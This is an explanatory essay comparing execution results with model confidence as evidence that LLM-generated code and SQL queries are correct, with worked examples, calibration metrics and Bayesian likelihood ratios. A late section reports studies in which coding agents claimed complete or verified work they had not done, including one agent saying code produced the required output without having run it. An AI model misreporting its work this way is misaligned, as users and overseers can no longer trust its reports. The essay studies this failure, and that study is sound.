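# Execution results and model confidence as evidence that generated code and queries are correct

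## What does it mean for a runtime result to outrank a model's confidence?

Large language models write functions, software patches and database queries from instructions in ordinary language. Evidence that this code is correct can come from the model or from running the code. The model can estimate correctness through a percentage, a written review or the probabilities it assigned to the text it produced, while a run returns a result. The two often conflict. A model can confidently explain a function that crashes on its first input, and a query can run without an error but return the wrong number. A runtime result outranks the model's confidence when we should trust the result over the confidence in such a conflict. Whether we should depends on what the run could show, and a failed run can show much more than a passing one.

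Execution feedback is any result of running a program or query, such as an error, an output, a trace of intermediate steps or a test verdict. Sun, Cai and Kok (2026) describe a typical system for business data in *Talk Less, Verify More*. Their software runs each SQL query that a model writes, then adds the outcome and any error message to the prompt for the next version.

Self-assessment is any estimate of correctness that comes from a model without running the code. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) sorts these estimates by origin. White-box signals come from inside the generation process, for example from the probability of each token (the short chunk of text a model emits at one step). Black-box signals come from sampling several programs for the same task and measuring how much they differ. Judge-based signals come from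 a model that reads the finished program and rates it. A rating from a model that didn't write the program still counts as self-assessment here, because the code hasn't been run.

The specification is what the program or query should do, whether someone wrote it down or only had it in mind. Tests are examples of it and cannot replace it. Meyer argues in *Seven Principles of Software Testing* (2008) that even a million tests are only instances, and he attributes several software disasters to extreme cases that nobody had thought of.

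An oracle is any means of judging whether a program's output is correct. William Howden coined the term in 1978. In a 1981 passage reproduced on the software-testing site DevelopSense, he listed tables, hand calculations, simulated results and informal design descriptions as possible oracles. For generated code, the oracle is usually the expected value in a test or the result of a reference query written by a benchmark's makers.

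A test oracle can accept an incorrect program, which is a false pass, or reject a correct one, which is a false failure. The essay *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* has an example of each. A program that needs ten hours to return 4 for 2+2 passes a test that checks only the number. A network printer fails a test with a one-minute limit because it was properly finishing somebody else's long document first. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the ideal oracle formally. D(a) means that the oracle accepts an observed behaviour a, and G(a) means that a "ground truth" oracle, which always gives the right answer, accepts it. D is sound if D(a) implies G(a), which rules out false passes, and complete if G(a) implies D(a), which rules out false failures. In general no test oracle is both, and outside trivial cases nobody has access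 to G.

### One question, three queries

A shop has a table called orders:

| id | customer_id | month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 |
| 2 | A | 3 |
| 3 | B | 3 |
| 4 | C | 4 |

The question is how many customers ordered in March. The answer is 2, customers A and B. A model might offer any of these:

```sql
-- Query 1
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT client_id) FROM orders WHERE month = 3;

-- Query 2
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE month = 3;

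-- Query 3
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM orders WHERE month = 3;
```

Query 1 names a column that does not exist, so the database returns an error. Query 2 returns 3, which is wrong because it counts customer A's two March rows separately. COUNT(*) computes the number of input rows, according to *Aggregate Functions* in Crunchy Data's copy of the PostgreSQL manual. Query 3 counts each customer once and returns 2.

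A model could write "this query counts the customers who placed an order in March" about any of the three queries, in the same assured tone. Sun and colleagues see this as a danger for business software because the person reading the result has to validate the query and may not have the technical knowledge to do it.

Even the error from Query 1 depends on the database. For compatibility with MySQL, SQLite has long treated a double-quoted name that matches no column as a string. If client_id were in double quotes, Query 1 would count one distinct string and return 1 instead of an error.

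### Token probabilities and program behaviour

A language model writes code one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a program y of T tokens, written in answer to a prompt x, a common confidence score is the mean log-probability:

(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Every term in the sum concerns the choice of the next piece of text, and none includes the program's inputs or outputs. A program is correct, however, if its output satisfies the specification for every input it should handle. Dijkstra's *Structured programming* (1969) describes an assertion of correctness as one about the net effects of the computations that a program may evoke.

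The two are still related, because a model trained on a lot of working code tends to give working code a high probability. But the relationship is weak. Queries 2 and 3 differ only inside one pair of brackets, and COUNT(*) is so common in SQL that Query 2 could easily get the higher score. Rathnasuriya and Yang give a real example of two programs for the same task with similar mean token confidence. The program that compares every pair of elements in a list passes its tests, while the one that compares only neighbours fails. They call a failing program with a high reliability score an overconfident failure, and in their measurements failing programs often scored about as high as passing ones.

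When a model says it is "95% sure" of its code or writes a review of it, it is generating more text. That text may be informative, as a human reviewer's reading is, but it is still a prediction of what the code will do, whereas running the code shows what it did on at least one input.

### What each kind of runtime evidence establishes

Runtime evidence comes in grades, from weakest to strongest.

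| Evidence | What it establishes | The three queries |
|---|---|---|
| The code parses | The text obeys the grammar of the language. | All three pass. |
| The code runs | Execution finishes without an error on this input and in this environment. | Query 1 fails. |
| The output has the right form | The result is the kind of thing the question calls for, such as a single whole number. | Queries 2 and 3 pass. |
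| The code passes visible tests | The output matches the expected value on examples that were available while the code was being written or chosen. | Queries 2 and 3 pass the test below. |
| The code passes hidden tests | The output matches on examples that played no part in writing or choosing the code. | Only Query 3 passes the test below. |

Suppose the visible test is a smaller table without the row (2,A,3), and the expected answer is 2. Each remaining customer has one order, so counting rows gives the same number as counting customers, and Query 2 and Query 3 both pass. The hidden test is the full orders table, where the expected answer is still 2 but Query 2 returns 3.

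Hidden tests rank higher than visible ones because an author can fit code to visible examples, deliberately or not. But this ranking assumes the tests are of similar quality. The query `SELECT 2` passes both of these tests without reading the table, but it would have failed a single visible test with a different expected answer.

### Rejecting and certifying

A single wrong output shows that a program is incorrect, regardless of the model's confidence, because a correct program gives the right output for every input. But a test can report a false failure if the expected value is wrong or the environment is broken. If the environment works and no correct program would fail the test, a failure outranks any amount of confidence.

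Testing can prove that code is correct only if it covers every possible input. Dijkstra thought there were too many possible inputs to demonstrate correctness by sampling, and concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Meyer, writing four decades later, says even ten million test runs cover a tiny fraction of the possible cases. He argues that the only incontrovertible link between tests and quality is negative, in that a failed test falsifies, in Karl Popper's sense, the claim that the program is correct. A deterministic function with two true-or-false inputs is an exception, since it has only four cases and four runs with a reliable oracle can establish whether it is correct. For most code, a pass is evidence of correctness, and its strength depends on how likely an incorrect program was to fail.

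Leftover doubt about each component also compounds. Dijkstra noted that if a program has N components, each correct with probability p, the whole program works properly with probability at most pᴺ. For a hundred components at 99% each, that limit is about 37%.

A tester can often reject a result without a full oracle. Elaine Weyuker argued in 1980 that complete oracles are seldom attainable and that testers rely on partial ones. A person who cannot multiply 1.465732 by 2.74312 in their head can still reject 7,000,000 as the answer. The orders table has only three customers, so any answer above 3 is impossible. Query 2's wrong answer is 3, so it passes this check. A crash is the easiest partial oracle to use. Barr and colleagues class it as "implicit", an obvious fault that a tool can detect without a detailed specification. Query 1 crashes, so it can be rejected this way.

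Database queries are especially hard to verify in everyday use. Someone who asks how many customers ordered in March usually has no expected value to compare the result with. Outside a benchmark, then, the only evidence that a query is correct is often that its result has a plausible form, and the result of Query 2 does too.

### From execution-guided decoding to agents

*Robust Text-to-SQL Generation with Execution-Guided Decoding* (Wang, Tatwawadi and colleagues, 2018) describes an early use of runtime results to reject queries in neural SQL generation. As the model writes a query, it keeps a shortlist of its most probable partial queries. The decoder runs each partial query as soon as it can be run, and drops it if it raises an error or returns nothing. At the end, the decoder picks the most probable remaining query, so the model's probabilities only decide among queries that execution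 has not ruled out. The decoder rejects empty results because Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that every question has a non-empty answer.

Rejecting queries that fail to run does not ensure that the remaining ones are correct. On WikiSQL, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, execution errors in the stronger of the two models fell from 10.70% to 0.01%. Execution accuracy, the share of queries whose results match those of the reference query, rose from 78.4% to 83.8%. So 16.2% of the final queries were still wrong, and practically all of them ran. On ATIS, a set of flight questions that require more complex SQL, errors fell from 10.5% to 6.3%, and accuracy rose by only 0.9 points.

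In 2021 test results became the standard measure for general-purpose code. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, released 10,000 problems and judged programs by running them on test cases. APPS averages 21.2 test cases per problem, according to the overview *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024), compared with three in MBPP, a set of 974 beginners' tasks. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They argued that comparing a program's text with a reference solution cannot account for the many different programs that do the same thing. When they scored samples by textual similarity, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

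Chen and colleagues reported results as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples passes the tests. If c of the n samples for a problem pass, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The score is the average of these estimates over all problems. If the three March queries were the samples and only Query 3 passed, pass@1 would be 1/3 and pass@2 would be 2/3.

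The same experiments compared confidence with execution as ways to choose among samples. A version of OpenAI's Codex model solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, choosing the one with the highest mean log-probability solved 44.5%, and choosing one that passed the unit tests solved 77.5%. Execution improved the result far more than confidence did, but the comparison favored execution because the same unit tests were used to choose the sample and to grade it. The 77.5% is therefore the score a perfect selector would reach, and it counts any incorrect programs that passed the tests as successes.

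Later methods use execution without the grader's tests. *CodeT* (2022) chooses among samples by running them on model-written tests. *Query and Conquer* (2025) samples several SQL queries and compares their results with one another, so it needs no expected value. Other methods send the result back to the model. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) gives the example of CodeGen-Test, which adds a testing step to generation and uses the results to revise the program. *EGREFINE* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes uses of execution feedback in text-to-SQL ranging from filtering and re-ranking candidates to iterative repair and self-correction among several cooperating models.

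In a coding agent, the harness, which is the software around the model, routinely runs the code the model writes and returns the output so that the model can revise and try again. Sun and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds. The two kinds of evidence can look alike in such a system. An agent's closing message that all tests pass is text the model generated, so it is a self-assessment, while the execution feedback is the harness's record of the test run, if there was one.

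## How well does a model know whether its own code is right?

A confidence score for code can be too high or too low overall, which is poor calibration, or no higher for correct programs than for incorrect ones, which is poor discrimination. Models often have both problems when they judge code without running it. Overconfidence is more striking and easier to correct, but someone deciding which program to trust needs a score that separates correct programs from incorrect ones.

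### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model writes ten programs, six correct and four incorrect, and two scoring methods rate them.

| | Six correct programs | Four incorrect programs | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 60% each | 60% each | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score B | 99% each | 95% each | 0.374 | 1 |

Score A gives every program 60%, and 60% of them are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the four failures. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about any predictor that always returns the average success rate. Score B is badly calibrated, because it averages 97.4% when only 60% of the programs work. But a user who accepts only programs scored above 97% gets all six correct ones and none of the failures.

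The calibration error in the table is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the programs into bins by stated confidence, and in each bin find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct programs. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of programs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

With ten bins of equal width, Score B's ratings all fall into the top bin, so its error is 0.974 − 0.6 = 0.374. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct program scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. The ten programs form 24 pairs of one correct and one incorrect program. Score B orders all of them correctly, while Score A gives both programs in each pair the same score.

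The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower is better, and Score A gets 0.24 while Score B gets 0.36. Always stating the overall success rate p would give a Brier score of p(1 − p), which here is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so Score A does no better than that baseline.

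Recalibration uses known outcomes to convert a model's scores into realistic probabilities. Platt scaling, a common method, fits a logistic curve to do this. It could make Score B almost perfect by raising the 99% scores and sharply lowering the 95% scores, but it cannot help Score A, because identical scores always convert to identical probabilities. Any conversion that keeps the programs in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged.

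Real scores can behave like Score A. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) generated 20 programs at a time for each of 100 security-related tasks. One of their confidence scores was the share of the 20 that passed verification. Its calibration error was almost zero by construction, but it could not separate good from bad programs for the same task, and computing it required running all 20.

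### Signals from the generation process

Rathnasuriya and Yang tested how well a model's own probabilities and similar signals identify failing programs. They used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, OpenCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder. The tasks came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add stronger tests to HumanEval and MBPP. For each program, they computed 17 signals at the generation stage, including token probabilities, disagreement among up to ten samples, and another model's rating of the code. They also computed six "prefill" signals from the prompt alone, before the model had written any code.

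For each pair of model and benchmark, the best of the 17 generation-stage signals had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696. The best signal therefore ranked a failing program as riskier than a passing one only 60% to 70% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate what a user could expect, because the user would have to know in advance which signal to pick. The best signal for Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval+ had an AUROC of 0.681, but the same signal had an AUROC of 0.503 for OpenCoder on the same tasks. A model judge's ratings were below 0.55 in six of the eight settings.

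The highest prefill score was 0.70, for CodeLlama on HumanEval+, which was higher than any generation-stage score for that model and benchmark. Most of the other prefill scores were closer to chance. Prefill signals exist before the model writes any code, so they cannot reflect mistakes in the code and presumably reflect how hard the task is.

Token probabilities differ little between correct and incorrect programs, which helps explain the weak results. On HumanEval+, the average token probability was above 0.93 for passing and failing programs alike, and the two averages differed by only about 0.01. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that make heavy use of libraries, failing programs had the higher average for two models. CodeLlama's failing programs, for example, averaged 0.956 and its passing programs 0.943. Rathnasuriya and Yang also looked at only the least confident tenth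 of the tokens in each program, in case a mistake lowered confidence in just a few tokens. On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama was more confident in these tokens when the program failed (0.730) than when it passed (0.602).

A user might still benefit from accepting only the programs with the highest confidence. On MBPP+, this raised CodeLlama's accuracy from 46.0% for all programs to 65.8% for the most confident tenth. Keeping the most confident quarter raised Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy from 65.9% to 80.0%. For OpenCoder, the same filter lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 67.4%. On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder solved few tasks overall, and the most confident tenth of their programs contained no correct ones. Filtering by confidence can therefore help with one model and hurt with another, and a user needs test results to find out which.

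Instruction tuning does not reliably make a model's confidence better at separating passing programs from failing ones. After tuning, OpenCoder's average confidence in its failing MBPP+ programs rose from 0.869 to 0.922. Its confidence in passing programs rose by a similar amount, so its AUROC stayed near chance, at 0.523 before and 0.509 after. DeepSeek-Coder also became more confident in its failing programs, but its AUROC improved from 0.439, where failing programs tended to get higher confidence than passing ones, to 0.565.

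Recalibration brought the probabilities closer to actual pass rates but didn't make them much more useful. For CodeLlama on MBPP+, Platt scaling cut the Brier score of average token confidence from 0.459 to 0.248, the same score as always predicting a 46% chance of success, which is CodeLlama's overall pass rate. The other models and signals improved on that baseline by at most 4%.

Rathnasuriya and Yang also instructed the models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident, and otherwise to write "I don't know". In their main example, OpenCoder was asked for a program that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares. It did not abstain, and wrote a program that checks for a sum of two squares. The other models behaved similarly, although Rathnasuriya and Yang describe this as a qualitative pattern and give no abstention rate.

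The study's most hopeful result is that failing programs had a higher effective rank than passing ones in many middle and later layers of CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval+. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the hidden states, the model's internal representation of a program, vary. The hidden states may therefore contain information about correctness that the token probabilities do not. However, this part of the study was exploratory, and a difference between averages does not show that anyone could use effective rank to tell whether an individual program is correct.

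### Asking an agent about a patch

The four models above are small, and each wrote a single function without any tools. Larger models working as agents can explore a repository and explain their judgment, which ought to help. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repository changes that average 107 lines across about four files. One agent wrote a patch, and another agent built on the same model estimated the probability that the patch would succeed. The second agent could read files, search the code and look through the version history, but it could not run anything.

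The table compares the estimates with success on the benchmark's tests, some of which have faults of their own.

| Model | Measured success | Predicted success after seeing the patch | AUROC before the patch | AUROC after the patch | AUROC when told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

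All three models predicted at least twice as many successes as there were. They were overconfident about failing patches more often than they were underconfident about successful ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failing patches were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful patches were below 30%.

For each model, the estimate made before seeing the patch separated successes from failures slightly better than the one made afterwards. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the assessor from the difficulty of the task. One task, for example, was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before seeing the patch, the agent gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the exact name of an underlying browser setting would be hard to get right. After seeing a tidy patch, it gave 82%, but the patch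 failed.

With only 100 tasks and scores this close, the result is suggestive at best. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the patch and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. None of the differences between the two estimates was statistically significant. There is better evidence that both estimates are weak than that the pre-patch estimate is stronger.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found that seeing more of the work often does not help a model judge whether it will succeed. They asked ten models for a new estimate after every step of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another repository benchmark. Only four models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than at the start. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. In the experiment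 by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 instead became less confident, and its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. But the estimate fell somewhat more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points), so the growing doubt did not help identify the failures.

Feedback about earlier tasks can correct a model's overall confidence without making it better at telling which tasks it will solve. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that the model could solve about half. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline around half of the contracts but became no better at telling which ones to decline. Its profits still rose, because it could already rank contracts by likely success better than chance and only needed more realistic caution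 to benefit from that. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and made almost no profit.

### Telling the model to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also told the assessing agent to search for bugs before giving its estimate. One failed patch to the Open Library code added a missing identifier to the list of fields that a search retrieves. The agent without the bug-search instruction gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The agent with the instruction noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

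On average, this instruction reduced overconfidence in all three models. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The instruction also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error by making the model more pessimistic about patches in general rather than by helping it find real bugs. Its estimates fell by 12 points on failing patches and by 11 points on successful ones. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates gave a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. Kaddour and colleagues do not say whether they fitted the scaling on separate tasks, so 0.01 may be optimistic. Even if that figure holds up, the rescaled estimates still have an AUROC of 0.58, so a user would know that about a third of the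 patches work but have little idea which ones.

The prompt may have helped the other two models more. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates fell by 18 points on failing patches and 5 on successful ones, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 16 and 8, respectively. We would expect this pattern if the reviewers were finding real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Agreement between models is weak evidence if they are all overconfident in the same way. Before seeing a patch, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right.

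### Unfamiliar languages, security and repositories

Overconfidence also varies with the kind of task. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their ability the most. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tests for this pattern in six models and 37 programming languages, mostly with multiple-choice questions. The models were more overconfident in rare languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon than in Python or JavaScript. Weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 were also more overconfident than GPT-4o.

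This result calls for caution for several reasons. Choosing an answer about Perl's syntax is a different skill from judging a program one has written, and the effect was weaker when the models generated code. The paper's statistics are also hard to interpret, because the correlations are identical for the comparison between languages and the comparison between models, and are described in the text as showing more overestimation where performance is higher, which is the opposite of the paper's main claim. Some of the pattern is also arithmetic, since a model that states 90% confidence in every language will have the largest gap wherever it does worst, even if it is not especially unaware of its weakness there. The paper leaves open whether the effect is purely statistical. Either way, a user has reason to discount a model's stated confidence more when the language is rare.

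Siddiq and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next write a total of 36,000 programs, then state how confident they were that the code worked and that it was secure. They counted a program as secure only if it passed its functional tests and resisted a set of attacks.

All three models were overconfident about whether their code worked and whether it was secure, and more so about whether it worked. For GPT-4o-mini, the calibration error was 0.55 to 0.59 for function and 0.40 to 0.43 for security. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, it was about 0.77 and 0.25. Some of the security figures differ between tables in the paper, but the error for function is higher in all of them. According to Siddiq and colleagues, this is because an insecure library call is visible in the code, whereas a missing import or a wrong assumption about the test environment may only show up when the code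 runs. If they are right, self-assessment is least reliable for function, which is also what execution is best at checking.

Security estimates were much worse for patches to real repositories. GPT-4o-mini's calibration error rose from 0.41 to 0.70, and the share of its outputs that were insecure despite a confidence of at least 80% rose from 17% to 83%. Depending on the model, 45% to 82% of the increase in calibration error came from patches that did not build, which trying to build the project would have exposed.

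When Siddiq and colleagues discarded programs that failed functional tests before asking about security, the calibration error for the remaining programs fell by 31% to 39%. Some of this improvement follows from their definition, which counts any program that fails its functional tests as insecure. The filter also removed between 46% and 86% of the programs.

### Newer models

The studies above only cover models released up to around the beginning of 2026. The closest evidence for later models is less direct, because *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asks them for their confidence in answers to questions rather than in code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all of its answers between 90% and 100%, which leaves little room to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave a wider range of estimates. Both companies' models were sometimes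 confidently wrong.

For code, recent work has looked more at the reports that agents write when they finish. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then compared each coding agent's final report with the record of what it had done. Nine reports made claims that the record did not support, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, although it had never run that version of the file. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. An agent's admission of failure seems to deserve much more trust than its claim of success.

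*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) finds a similar imbalance. Overstated success accounted for 69.3% of the cases in which a user challenged an agent's report and the agent conceded the point. Users probably challenge claims of success more often than admissions of failure, so this figure may exaggerate the imbalance. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests a possible cause, which is that training may reward the appearance of finished work without reliably checking that the work is finished. Harder tasks take more effort to complete, but claiming to have completed them still takes little.

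### The case for self-assessment

Self-assessment still has advantages. Token probabilities take almost no extra computation, and an estimate based on the prompt is available before the model writes anything. Neither needs a test, an expected value or a working copy of the user's environment, which helps when nobody knows the right answer to a database query or when a repository takes hours to set up. Even a weak ranking can be better than reviewing programs in random order. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends using agents' stated confidence to rank cases, and treating it as a probability only if it has been recalibrated.

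The best result for judging code without running it comes from *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026). An agent explored each repository and wrote a weighted checklist of what a correct patch must do, and another model marked which items each patch satisfied. The checklist cost about 25 cents per task, and judging each patch cost about half a cent. The method was used to score 7,291 patches from 15 coding systems on SWE-bench Verified. On the 400 tasks with both passing and failing patches, the average AUROC within a task was 0.826.

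The AUROC that Gerek's team found is far above the 0.51 to 0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues found, but Gerek's team compared patches from many systems for the same task, while Kaddour's compared one model's patches across different tasks. The model that wrote the checklists had also finished training after the benchmark's solutions became public, so it may have memorized some of them. The AUROC was 0.872 for passing patches that resembled the published solution and 0.763 for those that did not.

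The method also separates passing from failing patches less clearly for stronger coding systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gerek and colleagues found a gap of 0.480 between the average scores of passing and failing patches for the weakest system, but only 0.062 for the strongest. Part of the high AUROC may therefore come from distinguishing weak systems' patches from strong systems' patches. Judging patches is harder for a developer who relies on a single strong agent, because its failed patches satisfy nearly as much of the checklist as its successful ones.

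## How much should a pass, a failure or a confident claim change our estimate?

A model's confident claim that its code is correct is weak evidence, because models make such claims about failing code almost as often as about working code. Likewise, a passed test is strong evidence only if incorrect code would probably have failed it, and a test can run the code without being likely to catch its errors. The likelihood ratio measures both kinds of evidence on one scale. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the code is correct than if it is incorrect.

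### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A patch with a 35% chance of being correct has odds of 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. When a piece of evidence E arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

P(correct | E) / P(incorrect | E) = [P(E | correct) / P(E | incorrect)] × [P(correct) / P(incorrect)]

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the posterior odds, the middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, and the last fraction is the prior odds, meaning the odds before seeing E. The posterior probability equals the posterior odds divided by one plus the posterior odds.

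A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the estimate, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of a prosecutor in a child abuse case who points out that the child rocks back and forth and that only 3% of non-abused children do so. The rocking is no evidence of abuse if 3% of abused children also rock, because the ratio is then 1.

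### An illustrative example

Suppose 35% of an agent's patches are correct, GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues. In that experiment, an ordinary review gave 72% of failing patches at least a 70% chance of being correct, a figure that apparently pools all three models. The other rates in this table are invented.

| Evidence | Share of correct patches | Share of incorrect patches | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
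|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 80% | 72% | 1.11 | 37% |
| Pass on a good test | 95% | 15% | 6.33 | 77% |
| Failure on the same test | 5% | 85% | 0.06 | 3% |
| Pass on a lenient test | 95% | 60% | 1.58 | 46% |
| Failure on a faulty test | 30% | 85% | 0.35 | 16% |

The first three results are easy to check by counting. Of 2,000 patches, 700 are correct and 1,300 incorrect. The reviewer is highly confident in 560 correct and 936 incorrect patches, so 37% of these are correct. The good test passes 665 correct and 195 incorrect patches, so 77% of passing patches are correct. The remaining 35 correct and 1,105 incorrect patches fail, so only 3% of failing patches are correct.

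The 80% figure is invented but realistic. With these two rates, high confidence has an AUROC of 0.54, which is within the range of 0.51 to 0.58 that the three models in the experiment scored when they reviewed finished patches.

The instruction to look for bugs cut the share for incorrect patches from 72% to 45%. But if the share for correct patches also fell, from 80% to 50%, the likelihood ratio would still be 1.11.

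The probability that a passing patch is correct depends on the prior as well as the test. Concluding that it is 85% because only 15% of incorrect patches pass the good test ignores the prior, a mistake known as the base rate fallacy. On harder tasks, where only 5% of patches are correct, a pass raises the estimate to just 25%. If we don't know the prior, we can try a range of plausible values. For priors from 20% to 50%, a pass gives an estimate between 61% and 86%, while a failure gives one between 1% and 6%, so a failing patch is probably wrong throughout this range.

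### Why running the code is not enough

The lenient test in the table also runs the code, but it passes 60% of incorrect patches, so a pass raises the estimate only from 35% to 46%. A reviewer who was highly confident in 80% of correct patches and only 10% of incorrect ones would provide a likelihood ratio of 8. That reviewer's confidence would be better evidence than a pass on the good test, even if the reviewer never ran the code. Bayes' rule allows for such a reviewer, but Kaddour's reviewers fell far short of that ratio.

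The likelihood ratio of a pass also depends on which wrong programs the model might have written. Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026), in *Skeleton Coding*, prove this with two designs for the same function. Each design allows 2ᵈ programs that behave differently and are equally probable before testing, and only one of them is right. A test rules out at most one wrong program under the first design, but half of the remaining candidates under the second. For d = 10, the second design needs ten tests to identify the right program, while the first needs 1,023. Ten tests under the first design leave 1,014 candidates, so about 99% of the wrong programs pass all ten. The user therefore cannot tell how strong the evidence from ten passes is without knowing how the agent structured the code.

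A test may also be wrong itself. Silva and Perera (2026), in *BACE*, describe a system that generates programs and tests together and estimates the probability that each is right. If b is the probability that a test is valid, the likelihood ratio of a pass is:

[b + α(1 − b)] / [βb + γ(1 − b)]

Here α is the probability that correct code passes an invalid test, β is the probability that incorrect code passes a valid test, and γ is the probability that incorrect code passes an invalid test. Silva and Perera set these to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25 for generated tests, and start with b, the probability that a test is valid, at 0.2. Before the system's learning rate shrinks the update, a pass multiplies the odds that the code is correct by only 1.17, and a failure multiplies them by 0.95. Running an untrusted test therefore gives about as much evidence as the confident claim in the table. If b rises to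 0.9, a pass multiplies the odds by 4.4 and a failure multiplies them by 0.11. If b falls below about 0.16, a pass lowers the odds.

### Why a failure can settle more than a pass

One valid counterexample outweighs any number of passes. Correct code never fails a valid test, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0 and reduces the odds of correctness to 0, however high they were before. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 1 divided by the share of incorrect programs that pass. This ratio is finite as long as any incorrect program could pass, so repeated passes can raise the odds without making correctness certain.

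Silva and Perera build this asymmetry into their system. They fully trust the sample inputs and outputs that come with each programming problem, so failing one of these examples reduces a program's odds of being correct to zero. Passing one multiplies those odds by at most 5, because they assume that 20% of incorrect programs would pass too.

Tests that only check outputs cannot show whether a program meets other requirements, such as using little memory or being easy to maintain. Golatkar and colleagues prove that such tests do not change the relative odds of programs with the same outputs. If half of the programs with the right outputs are acceptable, weighted by how likely the agent is to write them, then no set of output tests can raise the probability of an acceptable program above 50%.

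A failure is decisive only if the test is valid. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) treats a generated program as a conjecture and a failed test as a counterexample relative to the oracle. He notes that the counterexample's strength depends on assumptions about the oracle, the sandbox and the harness. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. An experiment can test a hypothesis only together with the experiment's own assumptions, so a failed prediction may mean that one of those assumptions is false.

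This is why a failure on the good test in the table leaves a 3% chance that the patch is correct, rather than none. The faulty test rejects 30% of correct patches, so a failure on it leaves a 16% chance. In general, a pass is strong evidence when few incorrect programs pass, and a failure is strong evidence when few correct programs fail.

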